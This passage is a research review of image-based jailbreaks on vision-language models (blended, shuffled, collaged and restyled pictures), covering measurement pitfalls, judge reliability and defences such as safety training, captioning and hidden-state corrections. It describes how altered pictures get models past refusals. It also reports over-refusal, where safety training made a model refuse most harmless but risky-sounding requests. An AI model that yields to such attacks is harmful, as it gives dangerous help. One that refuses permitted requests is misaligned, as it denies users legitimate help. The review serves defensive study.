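Published success rates for the same attack on the same model can differ tenfold. Jeong and colleagues used blended pictures to get harmful answers from GPT-4o to 74 percent of requests about physical harm. *OmniSafeBench-MM* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) reports a success rate of 7.53 percent for blending on GPT-4o. The two results don't contradict each other, because the studies used different requests and different rules for what counts as a success, and Jeong and colleagues kept the most harmful of 45 answers.

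Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, say that success rates can be compared only if they estimate comparable quantities and each is a valid measurement of its own quantity. A medical trial that compared two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one would fail the first condition, however many patients it had. Their examples are text jailbreaks, but both conditions also apply to altered pictures.

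### Repeated tries

If every try has the same chance p of success and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of n tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Yang and colleagues ran the full collage test six times on each of four commercial models, using a new random set of photographs each time. On average, 52.40 percent of the tries succeeded, and 74.10 percent of the requests got a harmful answer in at least one of the six rounds. If the tries were independent and each had a 52.40 percent chance of success, 98.8 percent of the requests would be expected to get a harmful answer at least once (1 − 0.476⁶).

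Part of this gap arises because the average combines subjects with very different success rates. Success per try ranged from 12 percent for requests about animals on GPT-4V to 89 percent for finance on Gemini 1.5 Flash. Applying the formula to each model and subject separately and then averaging the results gives about 90 percent. That is still well above 74 percent, so even within one subject, some requests succeeded repeatedly while others kept failing. About a quarter never succeeded, and the rest succeeded in an average of 4.2 rounds out of six. The researchers also set the models' temperature, which controls the randomness of their answers, to only 0.1 or 0.2, so a repeated request was less likely to get a different answer.

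The per-try rate estimates how often a single collage succeeds, and the six-try rate estimates what share of requests a persistent attacker could get answered. Comparing one attack's per-try rate with another's six-try rate can hide a real difference between them. On GPT-4V, the collage succeeded on 45.44 percent of single tries. The earlier attack that Yang and colleagues used for comparison succeeded on 45.06 percent of requests when any of six tries counted. Counted the same way, the collage was clearly ahead, by 45.44 to 20.33 percent per try and 71.86 to 45.06 percent over six tries.

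Chouldechova and colleagues describe this mistake in a published comparison of text attacks. A new method scored 89 percent and an established one 31 percent, but the new method's score was based on the best of 392 answers to each request, and the established method's on a single answer. A request that succeeds only 1 percent of the time has a 98 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries.

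They also tested repetition alone by sending 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83 percent succeeded at least once. An earlier study had reported 31 percent for the same requests with one try, and 88 percent for the best of 17 purpose-built jailbreaks. The two studies used different judges, so the difference between 83 and 88 percent means little, but most of the best jailbreak's apparent advantage could have come from repetition.

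Jeong and colleagues reported that blending succeeded on 63 percent of bomb-related requests to GPT-4V, but each request got 45 tries. If the tries were independent, an average chance of 2.2 percent per blend would be enough to produce that figure. The average must be higher if successes cluster on certain requests, as they did with the collage. Giving the unaltered picture 45 tries would show how much of the 63 percent came from blending rather than repetition. The shuffling and style attacks, which allowed up to ten tries, need the same comparison.

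### Requests, versions and filters

An average rate also depends on which requests go into it. In the collage test, GPT-4o's average was 42 percent, but leaving out the requests about animals and self-harm would raise it to 60 percent. The rate also depends on how the requests are worded. In the *MMJailBench* tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave harmful answers to 32.13 percent of requests when Wang and colleagues asked it to fill in a set structure, and to none when they gave it a system role to play.

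Some supposedly harmful requests are not harmful. The 160 requests that Chouldechova and colleagues reused include one for tips on adult dating apps. They checked the ten requests labelled as political activity against OpenAI's usage policy and found that answering would clearly break it in one case, be borderline in seven and be clearly allowed in two. A high success rate on such requests is weak evidence that a model is unsafe. The model also answers most of them without any alteration, which leaves less room for an alteration to raise the success rate.

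Settings can differ between models within one study. Yang and colleagues let the GPT models write up to 1,000 tokens and Gemini up to 2,048, and Gemini had the highest success rate. Its higher limit may explain part of the difference, because longer answers have more room for harmful detail, and Chouldechova and colleagues cite evidence that measured success rates change with answer length.

Readers need a model's exact version, as well as its name, to know what a study tested. Yang and colleagues give exact versions, such as the GPT-4o release of 6 August 2024, which makes their results easier to check. But a company can withdraw a version at any time. Google retired Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision in July 2024, so the researchers had to use Gemini 1.5 Flash instead.

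Commercial products may also have filters outside the model, and Zhao and colleagues designed their shuffling attack partly to get past them. A success rate measured through a company's interface therefore describes the whole product. Users need to know that rate, but it doesn't reliably show why the model itself refuses or answers. To explain refusals, researchers should count requests blocked by filters separately or use open models that they run themselves.

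### What the judges count as harmful

The judge models differ in age, training and what they count as a success. Zhao and colleagues used ChatGPT-3.5 to score answers for harm and fit to the request. Yang and colleagues used Beaver-Dam-7B, a smaller classifier trained on human feedback, which labels each answer harmful or not. Wang and colleagues used GPT-5 to score answers from 1 to 5 and counted only a 4 or 5 as a success, which requires help that someone could act on. An answer with only general or partial harmful information scores 3 and counts as a failure.

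This difference could matter for the collage results. In one successful attack on GPT-4o that Yang and colleagues print, the model gives an overview of steganography, the practice of hiding data inside ordinary files. It names common tools and techniques but doesn't explain in detail how to use them. The model did not refuse, but a stricter judge might have called the answer too general to count. Yang and colleagues report no human check of Beaver-Dam-7B's labels.

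Wu and colleagues did check their judge, GPT-4o-mini, and it agreed with the human majority on 46 of 50 answers, or 92 percent. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, because both the judge and the people labelled most answers as successes. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A majority of the human raters counted 40 answers as successes, and the judge counted 36. With those counts, the two would agree 63.2 percent of the time by chance. Their kappa is 0.78, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Pairs of human raters agreed with each other 90 to 94 percent of the time, so the judge did about as well as another person would.

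The judge disagreed with the majority on four answers and counted four fewer successes, so it must have missed four successes and added none. But the majority rejected only ten answers, too few to show that the judge rarely accepts failed attacks. A judge that wrongly accepted one in five failed attacks would still have about an 11 percent chance of making no mistake in ten.

Wang and colleagues compared GPT-5's judgements with those of human experts and found that the overall success rates differed by only 0.3 percentage points. Their agreement figures pool all the target models, including GPT-5 itself. Attacks on GPT-5 had the lowest success rate, and Chouldechova and colleagues cite research showing that judge models can favour their own output, so a separate check of GPT-5's answers would be useful.

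Pooled agreement can hide errors that distort a comparison. Let α be the true success rate, t the share of real successes that the judge accepts, and f the share of failed attacks that it wrongly accepts. The expected measured rate is

t · α + f · (1 − α).

Suppose attacks on two models both truly succeed half the time, and the judge labels 80 percent of each model's answers correctly. If the judge counts 76 percent of the successful attacks and 16 percent of the failed ones as successes for one model, that model's measured success rate will be 46 percent. If those figures are 90 and 30 percent for the other model, its measured rate will be 60 percent. The second model would look less safe only because the judge made different mistakes on its answers.

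Altering a picture could cause the same problem within one model. A shuffled picture may lead to more confused or invented answers, and Chouldechova and colleagues cite evidence that common judges mistake some invented answers for successful jailbreaks. Researchers should therefore check the judge separately on answers to altered and unaltered pictures.

Repeated tries also produce more false alarms. If a judge wrongly marks 5 percent of harmless answers as harmful and its errors are independent, a model that never gives a harmful answer would appear to fail on about 40 percent of requests after ten tries at each. The risk is greatest when the same judge chooses the answer and gives the final verdict. Using a second judge for the final verdict helps, as does having people read a sample of the chosen answers.

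### Scoring harm, fit and detail separately

Jia and colleagues tried to make attacks comparable by running them on the same set of requests and scoring them by the same rule. Their benchmark, *OmniSafeBench-MM* (December 2025), includes 13 attacks and 15 defences, and its requests cover 50 categories of risk, such as stereotyping. It introduced the three scores that Wu and colleagues later used for restyled pictures: harm (out of 10), fit to the request (out of 5) and detail (out of 5). An attack counts as successful only if all three scores are at least 3.

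The table shows the success rates on five commercial models. The last column gives the rates for an older attack that uses a generated picture related to the request, without blending or shuffling.

| Model | Collage | Shuffling | Blending | Related picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.73% | 6.13% | 4.93% | 5.14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.00% | 16.67% | 21.40% | 24.22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.27% | 3.47% | 1.40% | 2.87% |
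| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 23.40% | 11.40% | 9.73% | 9.27% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Flash | 47.53% | 22.47% | 30.20% | 31.42% |
| Average | 25.4% | 12.0% | 13.5% | 14.6% |

The collage had the highest success rate of the four attacks on every model. On average, shuffling and blending succeeded slightly less often than the related picture, which suggests that these alterations add little on these models. But the attacks also differ in their accompanying text, and the benchmark has no test that varies only the alteration.

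Separate scores for detail and harm give information that a single success rate leaves out. GPT-5's answers to the collage averaged 3.89 for detail but only 2.04 for harm, so many were probably detailed but mostly harmless. A test that counted every answer without a refusal as a success would have made GPT-5 look much less safe. Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers averaged 3.15 for detail with the collage but only 2.03 with blended pictures, so blending more often led to vague answers.

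The collage's rate on GPT-4o was 23.00 percent, compared with 42.24 percent per try in the original study. Requiring detail may explain part of the drop, but the requests also changed. Jia and colleagues do not name their judge model, report a human check of it or say how many tries each request got, so it is hard to tell which difference mattered most. There are also small inconsistencies, such as the supplement giving 29.80 percent instead of 30.20 for blending on Doubao.

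### The controls a sound test needs

Even with a perfect judge and equal numbers of tries, a high success rate doesn't show that the alteration caused the harmful answers. The following comparisons would separate the main possible explanations.

| Input | What it helps to show |
|---|---|
| Harmful request as text only | How often the model refuses without an image |
| The same text with a blank image | The effect of attaching any image |
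| The same text with an ordinary, unrelated photograph | The effect of ordinary picture content |
| Harmful request with the unaltered harmful picture | The rate before the alteration |
| Harmful request with the altered harmful picture | The effect of the alteration |
| Harmless request with an altered harmless picture | Whether the model can read altered pictures and still answers |

A request that refers to "the object in the picture" makes no sense with a blank image, so for the first three rows the researchers would have to name the object in the text. They should then test that wording with the harmful picture as well. Otherwise the model might refuse less often with the harmful picture only because the text no longer mentions anything harmful.

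Every row should include harmless requests, some of which sound risky, to show any shift in the refusal threshold. Jia and colleagues' three scores can't replace these requests. The fit score measures how well an answer serves a harmful request, so it can't show whether a model also refuses harmless ones.

Wang and colleagues included several of these controls, but their averages for these controls appear to cover only four of the 16 models. On those four, attacks succeeded 34.77 percent of the time without an image and 36.96 percent with a blank one. The blank image raised the rate more than noise or a nature photograph did, although all three effects were small. Claude Sonnet 4.5, unlike the other three models, had a relatively high rate without an image. The researchers did not test harmless requests.

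They also calculated a conditional success rate, which leaves out the requests that a model misread:

conditional rate = successes / (all tries − misread tries).

The ordinary success rate measures how often the whole attack works, while the conditional rate comes closer to measuring refusal alone. Reporting both for altered and unaltered pictures would show whether a strong alteration fails because the model refuses or because it can't read the picture. A judge will still miss some misreadings, because a short refusal doesn't show how the model interpreted the picture.

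Researchers should choose the alterations in advance, or choose them on one set of requests and test them on another. They should use the same requests in every row of the results table and count changes from refusal to harmful answer as well as the reverse. Margins of error should also reflect the number of different requests. The collage study ran 750 requests six times, which gave 4,500 answers per model. For a rate near 50 percent, 4,500 independent answers would give a margin of about 1.5 percentage points, while 750 would give about 3.6. Since the same requests tended to succeed in several rounds, the true margin lies between the two.

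### Results on newer models

Most of the published success rates for blending, shuffling and collages come from tests on models from 2023 to 2025. Jia and colleagues' comparison includes models as recent as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Wu and colleagues tested restyled pictures on the newer GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but did not test blending, shuffling or collages. OpenAI has since moved on to GPT-6, and *Jailbreak Connectivity* (2026) cites an October 2026 OpenAI safety page on jailbreaks of GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

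Broader evaluations of newer models cannot replace tests of altered pictures. *OpenRT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduced a toolkit of 37 attacks and tested 20 models. The average success rate was 13.44 percent against Claude Haiku 4.5, 22.94 percent against GPT-5.2 and 33.34 percent against Gemini 3 Pro Preview. These averages combine text attacks with image attacks, and some of the strongest methods adapt over several turns of conversation. Success rates against Grok 4.1 Fast ranged from 1.5 to 90.5 percent depending on the attack, so adding or removing a few attacks could change an average considerably.

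GPT-5.2's 22.94 percent is about ten times the 2.17 percent that GPT-5 scored on *MMJailBench*. The two tests used different attacks and requests, so the gap doesn't show that the newer model is less safe.

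## What each explanation implies for defence

If safety training covers too few kinds of picture, developers should train on more of them. If extra pictures distract the model, developers should simplify the input or direct the model's attention to the danger. If any image moves the refusal threshold, developers should correct the model's hidden states. If models miss harmful meanings, developers need a way to judge the picture, the question and the answer together. Researchers have tried versions of all four remedies, but mostly against ordinary image attacks rather than blends, shuffles, collages or restyled pictures. A defence can also work for reasons unrelated to the explanation that inspired it.

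### Training on more varied pictures

The model trained on VLGuard, which contains ordinary pictures, lost much of its advantage over LLaVA-NEXT in the shuffling experiments. This happened on MM-SafetyBench requests and on two other test sets. On HADES, a set of 750 harmful requests with matching pictures, its attack success rate was 91 percent lower than LLaVA-NEXT's before shuffling and 67 percent lower after. On pictures of harmful text, it was 34 percent lower before shuffling and 10 percent lower after.

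The protection therefore weakened in all three tests, as the coverage explanation predicts, but the model kept most of it on HADES and less than a third on the pictures of text. How far refusals generalise may depend as much on the requests as on the alteration. The attacker also shuffled the words, which complicates the comparison because a model that had learned to handle shuffled pictures well could still fail on shuffled words.

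The remedy would be to add altered pictures to the safety training, but the best evidence for it still comes from text. When Li, Sovrano and colleagues trained Llama3-8B on refusals written in their letter code, it again refused most coded requests. Training it on the same refusals in plain English barely helped. However, they tested the model on the same code it was trained on. The published work on these attacks does not show whether refusals learned from blended pictures would also protect against shuffled ones, which developers need to know.

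There are hints both for and against the idea that resistance to one kind of altered image spreads to others. Caution learned from pictures in a single style carried over to pictures of text, but Claude Opus 4.7's new resistance to one hidden-text attack, whatever its source, barely extended to a flowchart attack. If refusals do not spread, developers would have to add each new alteration to safety training after someone had found it.

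Visual safety training can also make a model refuse too much. When Zhang, Feng and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5-7B with a blank image attached, it refused 71.9 percent of harmless requests that sound risky if it had been trained with VLGuard, compared with 4.8 percent if it had not. The calculated sensitivity (d′) is about 1.1 for both versions, while the threshold (c) is −1.13 with VLGuard and 1.10 without it. On these requests, VLGuard added safety only by making the model refuse more readily, without improving its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

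That test puts VLGuard at a disadvantage because the requests do not refer to the image. Training on harmful pictures may have taught the model to recognise them, but a test with a blank image cannot measure this. Still, a fall in attack success is not enough to show that such training filled a gap in coverage, since the model may only have become more likely to refuse requests that come with pictures.

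Fine-tuning can also reduce some general ability. In *GuardAlign*, Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of adding VLGuard to LLaVA-1.5-7B. Adding it after normal training lowered all six reported scores, including accuracy on a large set of questions about pictures, which fell from 78.51 to 76.87 percent. Mixing it into normal training raised that accuracy to 79.18 percent but lowered a score for reasoning about pictures from 357.86 to 267.14.

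### Replacing the picture with a caption

A developer can remove distracting visual detail by replacing the picture with a written description. In a method called ECSO, the model first answers the request and judges whether its own answer is safe. If it judges the answer unsafe, it writes a caption for the picture and answers again with the caption in place of the picture, so that it receives any danger the caption describes as text.

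Wei, Li and colleagues tested this method without the first step, so LLaVA-1.5-7B received a caption for every picture. On HADES requests with harmful text and a matching picture, the attack success rate fell from 84.9 to 31.6 percent. When they reworded the text so that only the picture conveyed the harm, the rate fell from 67.0 to 44.1 percent. Captions leave out details that harmless questions need, and accuracy on school science questions fell from 64.0 to 57.8 percent.

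Zhu and colleagues found almost no such loss from ECSO on the same model. The model's accuracy on questions about pictures fell only from 78.51 to 78.39 percent, probably because the full method keeps the picture whenever the first answer seems safe. Captioning also slows responses. Jiang and colleagues measured an average of 3.65 seconds per harmless query with no defence and 10.66 seconds with ShiftDC, another defence that needs a caption.

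None of these captioning results come from blended, shuffled, collaged or restyled pictures. Captioning might do well on blends if the model can name both objects, and badly on shuffled pictures if it can't tell what they show. A caption of a collage could just list the panels, leaving the harmful request split up.

If captioning worked as a defence against collages, that would not confirm the Distraction Hypothesis either. Captioning removes the unrelated photographs, but it also removes the unusual format and the image itself, so the distraction, coverage and threshold explanations all predict that it should help.

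### Turning down parts of the picture

The method in *Dynamic Token Reweighting* keeps the picture but reduces the influence of some of its tokens. Jiang and colleagues give each image token a weight between 0 and 1, starting from 1. Let f(x) be the last token's hidden state for the original input and f(x_w) its state after the weights w are applied. Let u be a direction of length 1 that points from harmful requests towards harmless ones. The method looks for the weights that minimise

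f(x_w) · u + λ‖f(x) − f(x_w)‖.

The first term falls as the hidden state moves towards the harmful side, where the model tends to refuse. The second penalises large changes so the model can still use the picture. λ sets the balance between the two terms. Four rounds of adjustment are enough in practice. The method then deletes the tokens with the lowest weights, which saves some of the time the adjustment takes.

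On LLaVA-1.5-7B, this defence lowered the success rate of the strongest HADES attack from 80.8 to 9.1 percent. The average time for a harmless query rose only from 3.65 to 4.01 seconds. Jiang and colleagues also built an attack that takes the defence into account. On 50 requests to a related model, this attack succeeded 68 percent of the time without the defence and 18 percent with it.

The effect on ordinary use was mixed. On the related model, the score for recognising what a picture shows stayed at 50.3, but the mathematics score fell from 29.2 to 23.8, which the paper calls negligible. The researchers also compared their method with giving every image token the same lower weight, using a question about a picture of a man and a dog in a burning building. With all weights at 0.5, the model's answer described the man as holding a fire extinguisher, which the researchers marked as a hallucination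 because the picture contains none. With the optimised weights, the answer also mentioned a fire extinguisher, but the researchers marked it as accurate.

The method's success is poor evidence for the distraction explanation, even though the method turns down parts of the picture. It selects tokens by their effect on refusal, and these need not be the irrelevant ones. It also lowered the attack success rate with blank images from 47.3 to 7.3 percent, and a blank image has no content to distract the model. The threshold explanation fits that result better. Jiang and colleagues did not test blends, shuffles or collages. Attack success on a test set labelled "style" fell from 61.7 to 6.4 percent, but they do not explain what the label covers, so the result can't be counted as a test of restyled pictures.

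### Averaging over noisy copies

*SmoothGuard* (Su, Huang and colleagues, 2025) makes nine copies of the picture, each with random noise added, and has the model answer the same question about each copy and the original. A second model turns the ten answers into vectors, and a clustering program sorts them into two groups by similarity. The defence returns the answer closest to the centre of the larger group.

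Averaged over seven categories of harmful request, the attack success rate fell from 41.4 to 23.5 percent on LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 3.5 to 1.8 percent on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Accuracy on harmless questions stayed close to its original level. However, the model has to answer every question ten times, so this defence needs by far the most computation of these defences.

In these tests, the researchers optimised the attack image pixel by pixel to make the model comply. Random noise can disrupt such a pattern, but it would do much less to a collage, because every noisy copy still shows the same panels. The same applies to blended, shuffled and restyled pictures.

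A vote among copies could help an attack that usually works. If each of ten copies independently had a 70 percent chance of getting a harmful answer, more than half of them would get one about 85 percent of the time. This is only a rough guide, because the copies are not really independent and the method groups answers by wording instead of by harm. The method was not tested on any of the four alterations, and its success against pixel noise would not show why those alterations work.

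### Masking danger and strengthening a safety instruction

The defence that Zhu and colleagues propose has two parts. The first uses CLIP to compare small patches of the picture with written descriptions of unsafe content, and blacks out the patches that match. It finds matches with optimal transport, a method for pairing two sets of items so that the total difference between paired items is as small as possible. Here, the difference depends on how similar the vectors for a patch and a description are. The second part puts a short safety instruction before the request and strengthens the attention from the request's words to that instruction in the model's middle layers. The researchers added this because attention to such an instruction otherwise faded in deeper layers, and models sometimes began with a refusal and then gave harmful help after a word such as "however".

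On SPA-VL, a set of harmful questions about pictures, the two parts of the defence together cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's unsafe answers from 46.04 to 10.31 percent. The attention part alone cut them to 32.12 percent. With the defence, the whole test took 42 minutes instead of 37, and accuracy on ordinary questions about pictures rose slightly. The paper gives no result for masking alone, so it is unclear how much each part contributes to the combined effect.

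The method blacks out the dangerous parts of a picture and leaves the irrelevant ones, which is almost the reverse of removing a distraction. If a model can't see the weapon, it may give a harmless answer without having become better at refusing. The masking could also fail on a collage, where each piece of the divided request looks harmless, or on a blend that CLIP does not recognise. Zhu and colleagues did not test collages, blends, or shuffled or restyled pictures.

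### Subtracting the jailbreak-related shift

Wei, Li and colleagues designed their defence, JRS-Rem, to undo the jailbreak-related shift, the part of an image's effect on the hidden state that points from refused towards jailbroken inputs. It needs access to the model's internals but no further training:

1. The developer calculates the jailbreak direction d at each layer from 50 jailbroken and 50 refused examples.
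2. For each new request, the model processes the input once with the image and once without it. This gives the image's total effect on the last token's hidden state, Δh, and the jailbreak-related shift, s.
3. If s is more than 0.2 of the length of Δh, the defence replaces the hidden state h with h − s·d just before the model starts to answer. Otherwise, it changes nothing.

The subtraction leaves everything at right angles to d unchanged, including most of the information the model needs to describe the picture. The extra processing takes little time compared with generating a long answer.

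The table gives results for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The first column covers harmful text with a matching picture, and the second covers harmless text with a picture that conveys the harm.

| Defence | Attack success, harmful text | Attack success, harm only in picture | Science questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9% | 67.0% | 64.0% |
| Instruction to check for harm | 29.0% | 35.2% | 39.5% |
| Subtracting a blank image's effect | 74.5% | 52.6% | 45.2% |
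| Subtracting the shift towards safe text | 72.9% | 60.4% | 64.1% |
| JRS-Rem | 12.4% | 35.3% | 64.0% |

For the third and fourth rows, Wei, Li and colleagues ran earlier methods by Liu, Shang and colleagues and by Zou, Kang and colleagues themselves. Defences often do best in the papers that introduce them, so the ranking is less certain than the effect of JRS-Rem itself. A control supports that effect, because 84.2 percent of the attacks with harmful text still succeeded when the researchers subtracted an equally large part along a random direction.

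JRS-Rem is the only one of these internal corrections with published results on shuffled inputs. It was tested on three models using the HADES requests altered by the shuffling attack.

| Model | Ordinary pictures, no defence | Shuffled, no defence | Shuffled, JRS-Rem |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 73.7–84.9% | 85.2% | 14.9% |
| ShareGPT4V-7B | 55.1–71.7% | 79.4% | 8.3% |
| InternVL-Chat-19B | 24.9–38.9% | 68.9% | 9.3% |

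On LLaVA, attacks with ordinary pictures already succeeded nearly as often as attacks with shuffled ones, so JRS-Rem may mostly have removed the usual effect of attaching a picture. The InternVL result is more informative because shuffling raised the success rate by at least 30 points, and JRS-Rem brought it well below the rates for ordinary pictures. JRS-Rem also lowered the success rate with rotated or mirrored pictures to about 9 percent on LLaVA. There are no results for blends, collages or restyled pictures.

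The researchers describe the shuffled requests as a ready-made dataset. They don't report searching for new shuffles that work against the defended model, and such a search might have found some. They did test optimised pixel patterns against the defence, using 100 requests to LLaVA. An attacker who knew every detail of the defence succeeded at most 14 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for one without that knowledge.

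These results support the idea that movement along the jailbreak direction matters, but they don't show what causes the movement. A shuffled picture could push the hidden state that way because it distracts the model, because safety training never covered shuffled pictures, or because any picture would have that effect. The subtraction should help in all three cases. It also does more than correct a general threshold, since it acts only on inputs that resemble earlier jailbreaks.

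JRS-Rem has less to correct in newer models. It cut the success rate of the same kind of HADES attack against Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct from 2.4 to 0.9 percent, while accuracy on science questions fell from 86.8 to 85.3 percent. In tests by Zhang, Feng and colleagues, a blank image made that model stricter, so the shift that JRS-Rem removes may be uncommon in it.

### False alarms when correcting hidden states

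In July 2026, Yin and colleagues compared several such corrections at three layers in each of five models. They sent the same harmful requests with harmless pictures and with jailbreak pictures, and averaged how each kind of picture moved the model's state. The two average movements had a cosine similarity of 0.949 in the middle layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B, and at least 0.75 in all 15 combinations of model and layer. The researchers conclude that the direction of this movement mainly reflects the presence of an image, and that jailbreak pictures stand out by how far they move the state.

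Harmless pictures also move the hidden state along the shared direction, so a defence that monitors only that direction would have to detect jailbreaks by how far the state moves, which is a weak signal. Position along that direction alone separated jailbreak from harmless pictures with an average area under the curve of 0.66, where 0.5 is guessing. The value ranged from 0.44 to 0.99 across the 15 combinations.

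If the scores for jailbreak and harmless pictures follow normal curves of equal width, as in signal detection theory, 0.66 means that a detector set to catch 90 percent of the jailbreak pictures would also flag about 75 percent of the harmless ones.

Classifiers that used the whole hidden state did far better, averaging 0.99. They did about as well after the researchers removed the shared direction, so the hidden states must contain other differences between the two kinds of picture. The paper's claim that "Magnitude is the discriminator, not direction" therefore holds only when comparing average movements. But the classifiers may have learned to recognise the look of the test sets, such as pictures of text, and might raise false alarms on harmless pictures that look similar.

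The audit does not contradict JRS-Rem. A cosine similarity of 0.949 means the two average movements are about 18 degrees apart. JRS-Rem uses a different direction, along which the typical shares are above 0.3 for jailbreaks and below 0.1 for harmless inputs. Those shares correspond to angles about 12 degrees apart, which fits within the 18-degree gap the audit found. JRS-Rem therefore depends on a fairly small difference in angle.

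A developer could do without alarms by correcting every input that has a picture. When Yin and colleagues subtracted the average effect of harmless pictures in LLaVA's middle layer, refusals of jailbreak inputs rose from 15.9 to 61.9 percent, while a random change of the same size had no effect. They counted only answers that began with standard refusal phrases. With a judge model that also recognised softer refusals, the rates before the correction were much higher, and the average gain across the 15 combinations was 8 percentage points instead of 41.

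The correction never lowered accuracy by more than 2.6 points on harmless multiple-choice questions in English. But those questions do not sound risky, and neither the audit nor the tests of JRS-Rem measured refusals of harmless requests that do sound risky, such as a nurse's question about an overdose. A correction could therefore pass both sets of tests and still make a model refuse such requests.

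The right correction also depends on the model. An instruction to ignore the image raised refusals from 32.3 to 70.8 percent on Qwen2.5-VL-7B but had no effect on LLaVA-1.5-7B. The image direction from LLaVA-1.5-13B was nearly at right angles to the one from Pixtral-12B, and neither direction worked on the other model. If images make a model stricter, subtracting their effect would make it refuse less, as happened with harmless requests to Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct. The audit did not include blended, shuffled, collaged or restyled pictures.

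### Judging the picture and the question together

If models miss meanings that emerge from a picture and a question together, a defence has to consider both. The simplest way is to instruct the model to do so. In tests by Zhang, Fu and colleagues, an instruction to consider harmful content in a video before answering nearly eliminated harmful answers. The instruction in the table above has a similar purpose, and on LLaVA it matched JRS-Rem when only the picture conveyed the harm. But it also lowered accuracy on science questions from 64.0 to 39.5 percent, so it may make small models much less accurate.

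Xiao and colleagues tried to produce the same caution by changing the model's hidden states. They averaged the states for harmful written requests that the model refused, subtracted the average for harmful combinations of picture and text that it answered, and added the difference to the states for new inputs. In most layers this made the model more likely to refuse harmless questions too. But at layer 16 of Qwen3-VL-8B and layer 15 of Gemma-3-12B, just before the layers most involved in refusal, the effect was much larger on the harmful combinations. The full method starts from such a layer and trains the added vector to affect harmless inputs less while keeping its effect on harmful combinations, without changing the model's weights.

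The researchers added the same vector to the harmful combinations and the harmless inputs, but the effects differed, so the model must have processed the harmful combinations differently in some way that the vector could build on. This fits their finding that in most of the unsafe answers they read, the model responded to the risky content without treating it as dangerous. But the harmless inputs came from a separate set of questions about pictures, so the model may have been reacting to some other difference between the two sets. The researchers' safety benchmarks do not include any of the four alterations.

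### Input filters and checks on the answer

A filter that examines only the picture can't judge meaning that depends on the accompanying text. For example, a photograph of a kitchen knife is harmless with a question about chopping onions but may be part of a harmful request if the question is about hurting a neighbour. The filter also has to recognise what an altered picture shows, and its training may miss the same kinds of pictures as the model's safety training. However, it can stop a request before the model starts generating an answer.

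Checking the answer avoids the second problem, because the harmful help usually arrives in ordinary words, however strange the picture was. Chua, Wu and colleagues also found that harm became easier to detect in a model's hidden states once the model had begun to write. Nearly every success reported for these attacks is an answer that a judge model labelled harmful. A company that ran the same judge on every answer would have blocked those answers, at least until attackers adapted.

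The quality of the check matters a great deal, and in ECSO the model checks its own answers. Zhu and colleagues found that ECSO cut unsafe answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B on SPA-VL from 46.04 to 23.40 percent. Against an optimised image with harmful text, the rate fell only from 97.5 to 95.0 percent. A separate model might have checked the answers better, since the image would not have influenced it. But these figures cover the whole method, so the captions may also have contributed to the weak result.

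An answer such as "Yes, mix them in equal parts" can also look harmless without the question and the picture. An attacker can also ask for the answer in code, as in the experiments with coded text, where the researchers had to decode the answers before judging them. A checker therefore needs the question, the picture and the answer, and it still has to interpret the altered picture, with the answer as a clue.

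When most users are harmless, even a low error rate blocks many harmless answers. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is harmful, and the check on answers catches 90 percent of harmful ones and wrongly blocks 1 percent of the others. It would block about eleven harmless answers for every harmful one. An input filter with the same error rates would do equally badly, so the choice between them depends on which makes fewer mistakes on altered pictures. None of the defence studies described here compares the two on the same blended, shuffled, collaged or restyled pictures. Such a comparison would help developers choose a defence, but it would not explain much about why the attacks work, because a check on the answer can block a harmful one regardless of why the model complied.
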